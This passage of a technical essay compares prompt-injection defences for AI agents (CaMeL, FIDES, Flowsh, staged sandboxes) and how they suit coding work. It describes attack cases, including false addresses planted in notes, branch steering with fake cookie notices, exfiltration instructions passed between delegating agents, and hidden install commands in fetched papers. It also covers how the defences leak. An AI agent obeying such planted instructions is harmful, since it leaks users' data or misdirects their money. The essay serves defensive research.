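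The same policy would refuse Bob's real address if Bob didn't already have access to the report, and people often send a document because the recipient doesn't have access to it. Both addresses came from the notes, so the interpreter can't distinguish the real one from the false one and has to refuse both or prompt the user. If the false address belonged to the other colleague, the policy would allow it and the wrong person would get the email.

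The same four lines written by a programmer would be just as vulnerable to a false address. CaMeL removes the weakness specific to agents, which is that text they read can add lines to the program.

### Branches, retries and other agents

A program written in advance can still contain choices. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit them in agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. A plan for visiting a website usually includes a branch for closing a cookie notice. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. The attacker can't add a branch but can decide which one runs. One yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model selects between two paths, and twenty such answers could select among about a million.

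If the program stops with an error, CaMeL has the planner write a repaired version, and the error may depend on data the program has read. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that this retry loop runs outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels, so each attempt starts without the labels from earlier attempts. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit the damage, but without a formal guarantee.

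Garby and colleagues also found gaps inside the interpreter. In one, a program changes a variable only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, that line doesn't run, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret, and a later line can use it to reveal that the balance is high. Fenton described this kind of leak decades ago. An attacker who can't write the program would need the planner to produce such code by accident, so the practical risk is probably small. The researchers built a replacement interpreter and proved with the Lean proof checker that it has no flaws of this kind, though developers still have to label the sources correctly.

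Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a more serious gap when one agent delegates work to another. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. A second agent fetches the records, which contain a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator's planner never sees the records, but its program pastes the summary into a request to a third agent, which handles messages. The third agent's planner treats the request as coming from its user and writes a program with an extra line that sends the email.

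Each of the three agents had run CaMeL correctly, but a stranger's text had arrived as a user's request, as with the prompt that Anthropic's employee pasted into Claude Code. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by passing instructions and data between agents separately and using an interpreter that refuses any instruction containing a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tests without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and in none with the fix.

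### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, quote CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o because they could not fully reproduce them. CaMeL completed 53.6% of AgentDojo's tasks, and no attack succeeded. In their own runs without a defence, GPT-4o completed 83.0% of tasks, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues report that, for the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as ordinary tool calling.

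Others have since run CaMeL with different models and adaptations. *SecureClaw* (2026) used the released code through an adapter. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) wrote new attack cases because a recent model, even without a defence, had resisted all of the selected AgentDojo attacks.

| Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, published figures | 53.6% | 0% |
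| AgentDojo, Nikolaou and colleagues | 49 of 97 | not tested |
| AgentDojo, *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues | 37.5% | none |
| New cases, *The Devil is in the Context* | 27.5% | 2.5%, against 17.5% without a defence |

The completion rates vary so much partly because tasks fail for two different reasons. In the run by Nikolaou and colleagues, with Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 tasks failed because the planner's program didn't do what the task required, and policies blocked most of the other 26. A better model should fix many of the planning failures but not the policy blocks.

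Garby and colleagues separated the two causes by switching the policies off. Without them, CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of the banking runs, depending on the model, compared with 37.5% with the policies on. These percentages come from only 16 tasks, repeated three times. Five attacks succeeded in the 622 runs that finished without policies, and none succeeded in the 588 that finished with them. Writing the program first therefore provided nearly all of the protection in this test. About two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool call that the user's task would never include. The policies stopped the last few attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

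The policies would probably have looked more valuable against an attacker who adapted to the defence. AgentDojo's attacks are weak by current standards, and GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of those that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran against it without CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got a score of zero with a model that removes suspicious text from each tool's output, and their agent still completed 74% of the tasks. A zero on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that CaMeL is more secure than such a filter. The argument for CaMeL has to come from its design, because an attacker may find a wording that gets past a filter but can't add a line to a program written before the untrusted data is read.

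The new cases give some support to that argument. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the defences tested, but PromptArmor let through only 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. A developer would need a strong reason to choose CaMeL and give up more than two-thirds of those completed tasks to block another 5% of attacks. The agent's ability to move money or publish software might be such a reason.

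Planning in advance seems to hurt performance less as models improve. On a benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### Why debugging does not fit a program written in advance

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data contains. For example, forwarding the three latest emails is data-independent, but creating a calendar event only if one of them contains a meeting request depends on the data. By the paper's count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent.

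Debugging depends on the data at almost every step. For example, a test may fail with an error message that names a function, when the function is correct and the fault is in a settings file that nobody had mentioned. A planner that has seen none of this can't list the files to open or the lines to change.

The planner could instead write a loop that runs the tests, gives the output and the source code to the quarantined model, applies the patch it returns, and repeats until the tests pass. No untrusted text would have influenced that program, but the quarantined model would write each patch after reading untrusted text, and the next test run would execute that patch. The planner's program would stay fixed while running code that is just as changeable as any other agent's. A policy could block the patch, which would end the debugging, or require it to run in a sandbox, which is the advice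 that CaMeL was supposed to improve on.

Something similar happened in Garby and colleagues' banking tests, where one task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool, and with the policies off, an attacker's instructions ran as well.

Foerster and colleagues use plans that prepare for many possibilities. Their plans for computer tasks contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use. A debugging agent would presumably keep less, because bugs are much harder to predict than where a web page puts its cookie notice or login form.

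The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output before it sees any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description. A calendar tool has a format to describe, but a shell command can print anything. Christodorescu and colleagues also note that CaMeL assumes tools with a clear meaning. A shell fits that assumption poorly because it can run any program.

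*Twin Agent* (2026) divides the work differently for an agent that fixes real GitHub issues. One agent only suggests commands, which never run. A "Safe Agent" runs its own commands, and both agents see the output. The paper tested this design with instructions planted in the issue text, such as one to delete a file. The design allows a normal debugging loop, but it seems to rely on the project itself being clean, because an instruction hidden in a log file or a library would reach the Safe Agent through the command output.

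### FIDES: labels inside the ordinary loop

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues' own design, the model still chooses one step at a time in a loop, and ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. A typical policy allows an important action, such as sending money, only if everything that influenced the decision was trusted.

When data is combined, the result's label keeps the restrictions of every source. Text made from trusted and untrusted sources is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one file, and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cem may read something made from both. Normal work never loosens a label, so after the model reads one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks every important action for the rest of the session.

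FIDES delays this by hiding data. When a tool returns something untrusted, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool while its context stays trusted. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents. If the answer can only be yes or no, a policy may let the main model see it, because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. The main model can then decide whether to create a calendar event without reading the email containing the request.

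The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there were no attacks.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary loop, with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with labels and policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row shows the damage that spreading labels do, and the third shows how much of it the variables undo. Travel is an exception because its policies allow most actions even after the model has read untrusted text, so FIDES only added complexity, which GPT-4o handled badly. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised the Travel figure from 41% to 68%. With policies on, no attack succeeded once Costa and colleagues excluded a few cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

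The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company would not have a list of attacks to work from. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* calls it a strong assumption that users can say which tools and agents to trust. Systems that treat everything unlabelled as untrusted spare users that work, but they block legitimate actions without anyone noticing why.

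For a coding agent, the outcome depends almost entirely on what is labeled trusted. A typical project contains the team's own code and libraries written by hundreds of strangers. Labeling the libraries untrusted makes the agent's context untrusted as soon as it opens one, while labeling them trusted lets an instruction hidden in a library's documentation pass every check. Hiding the text in a variable doesn't help much, because an agent can't fix code it isn't allowed to read.

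A label could spread more slowly if it followed only the data that influenced the model's answer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes one method that does this and agrees with strict tracking in at least 85% of cases. But the method loses strict tracking's guarantee, because it may drop a label that mattered.

### Labels for shell commands

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the shell, where nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. It runs the command in a sandbox and tracks which files it opens and which servers it contacts. It adds labels only for what the command reads, not for every file it could have opened. It holds back file changes until the command has finished and checks each network request before it leaves. If the labels allow a file change or request, it goes ahead without a prompt. Otherwise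 the user decides.

In one Flowsh example, an agent compares a confidential design document with papers from the web. One paper contains an instruction to install a comparison program, which would send the document to an attacker. Flowsh lets the agent download and search the papers without asking the user. It interrupts only for the installation, with a warning far more informative than the name of a command: confidential data may leave, and protected files would change.

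Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that required approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test with no approvals, none of 19 attacks succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

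The Terminal-Bench result is the best evidence here that information-flow control can support real coding work, but the number of approvals would rise in a project where more files count as untrusted. People still have to judge the remaining approvals. Flowsh's explanations might help them do better than Anthropic's testers did, but that needs a separate test.

Flowsh also stores the labels with the files, so a file that an agent wrote under untrusted influence stays marked in later sessions. This provides some of the record that Cohen and colleagues wanted for project settings. A developer's editor running outside Flowsh would presumably ignore the mark.

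### Rules for trusting a value

Many approval prompts arise because the agent had to take a single value, such as Bob's address, from an untrusted source. Security researchers use the word endorsement for reclassifying such a value as trusted. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) discusses an agent that finds the name of a software package in a web post. Asking a second model whether the name is right would not be safe, because the name could itself be a phrase written to persuade that model to approve it. The check has to compare the value with something the attacker doesn't control, such as a fixed list. An attacker can then make the check fail but can't get a value of their choosing approved. In the meeting-notes example, the interpreter could check the address against the company directory, which would distinguish Bob's real address from a false one and spare the user a prompt.

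Garby and colleagues let their planner write endorsements into the program before it reads any data. With one model, this raised completed banking runs from 30 to 36 out of 48. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. An attack of the same kind succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation, and CaMeL's developers regard such cases as outside what it defends against.

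No label can settle that case, because the user asked the agent to act on the file's contents. False bills are an old kind of fraud that also works on human accountants. In coding, the equivalent is a bug report that describes correct behaviour as a fault. An agent could follow every rule and still remove a security check because a stranger had reported it as a bug.

Someone also has to write the policies. CaMeL's developers wrote theirs by hand for AgentDojo's small set of tools, and a model that wrote them would make the mistakes already described for the GitLab task. Nikolaou and colleagues show that when the program is written first, software can check it before anything runs. Their system represents the program as a set of states and tests rules about the order of events, such as no action before approval. It covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The other six depend on facts that appear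 only during the run, such as who can read a file at that moment. The system also caught all seven unsafe plans in the researchers' own test. A software team could use the same method to require that tests run before a release.

### Separate stages with separate access

Wang and Zheng propose a simpler arrangement that needs no labels. An agent becomes dangerous when the same process can read private data, read untrusted text and send data out. Their sandbox, Sandlock, can divide a job into stages joined by pipes, one-way channels that carry one program's output to the next. The operating system's kernel enforces separate restrictions on each stage. One stage reads the untrusted content without network access, and another has network access but does not read that content directly.

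For the meeting notes, the first stage would read the notes offline and print an address. The second would have the report and the mail connection. An instruction in the notes could take over the first stage completely, but it couldn't send anything from there. It could still make the first stage print a false address, which the second stage would receive through the pipe and use. Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock limits what each stage can do but not what the pipe carries, and that systems such as CaMeL remain useful for checking the data. They also leave it to the developer to divide the work sensibly between stages.

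The division has to cover the model as well as the code. If one model reads the output of the first stage and then writes the commands for the second, the hidden instruction reaches the second stage through the model's context, and the kernel has no basis for blocking it. A safe version would use a separate model session for each stage and pass only a narrow result between them. Wang and Zheng tested access rules and speed, but not whether agents can finish their work under such a division.

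Much coding work divides naturally into stages. One stage can download packages with no secrets present, and the next can edit and test with no network access. Cline's triage job would also have divided well. An offline stage could have read the issue and produced a category and a draft reply, and a second stage with permission only to post them would not have needed a shell.

The next table gives estimates of how well each design would support some ordinary coding tasks. They are based on the designs themselves, since nobody has tested all three on the same coding work.

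| Task | CaMeL | FIDES, with Flowsh for commands | Separate stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort public issues and post a reply | Well | Well | Well |
| Install listed packages and run the tests | Well, inside a sandbox | Well | Well |
| Fix a failing test in the team's own code | Poorly | Well, if the code counts as trusted | Well, offline |
| Fix a bug that a stranger reported | Poorly | With approval for protected files and publishing | Well, offline, with review before release |
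| Search the web for an unfamiliar error while debugging | Poorly | With approvals | Poorly |

CaMeL suits the routine jobs around programming, where someone could have written the script in advance. The other two can support much actual debugging, though neither guarantees that the resulting patch is harmless. The last task is hard for all three because the agent needs the private source code, web pages written by strangers, and the network at the same time, and each search it sends may contain part of the code. A developer could give the agent an offline copy of the documentation, which would help with common errors but not with newly reported ones.
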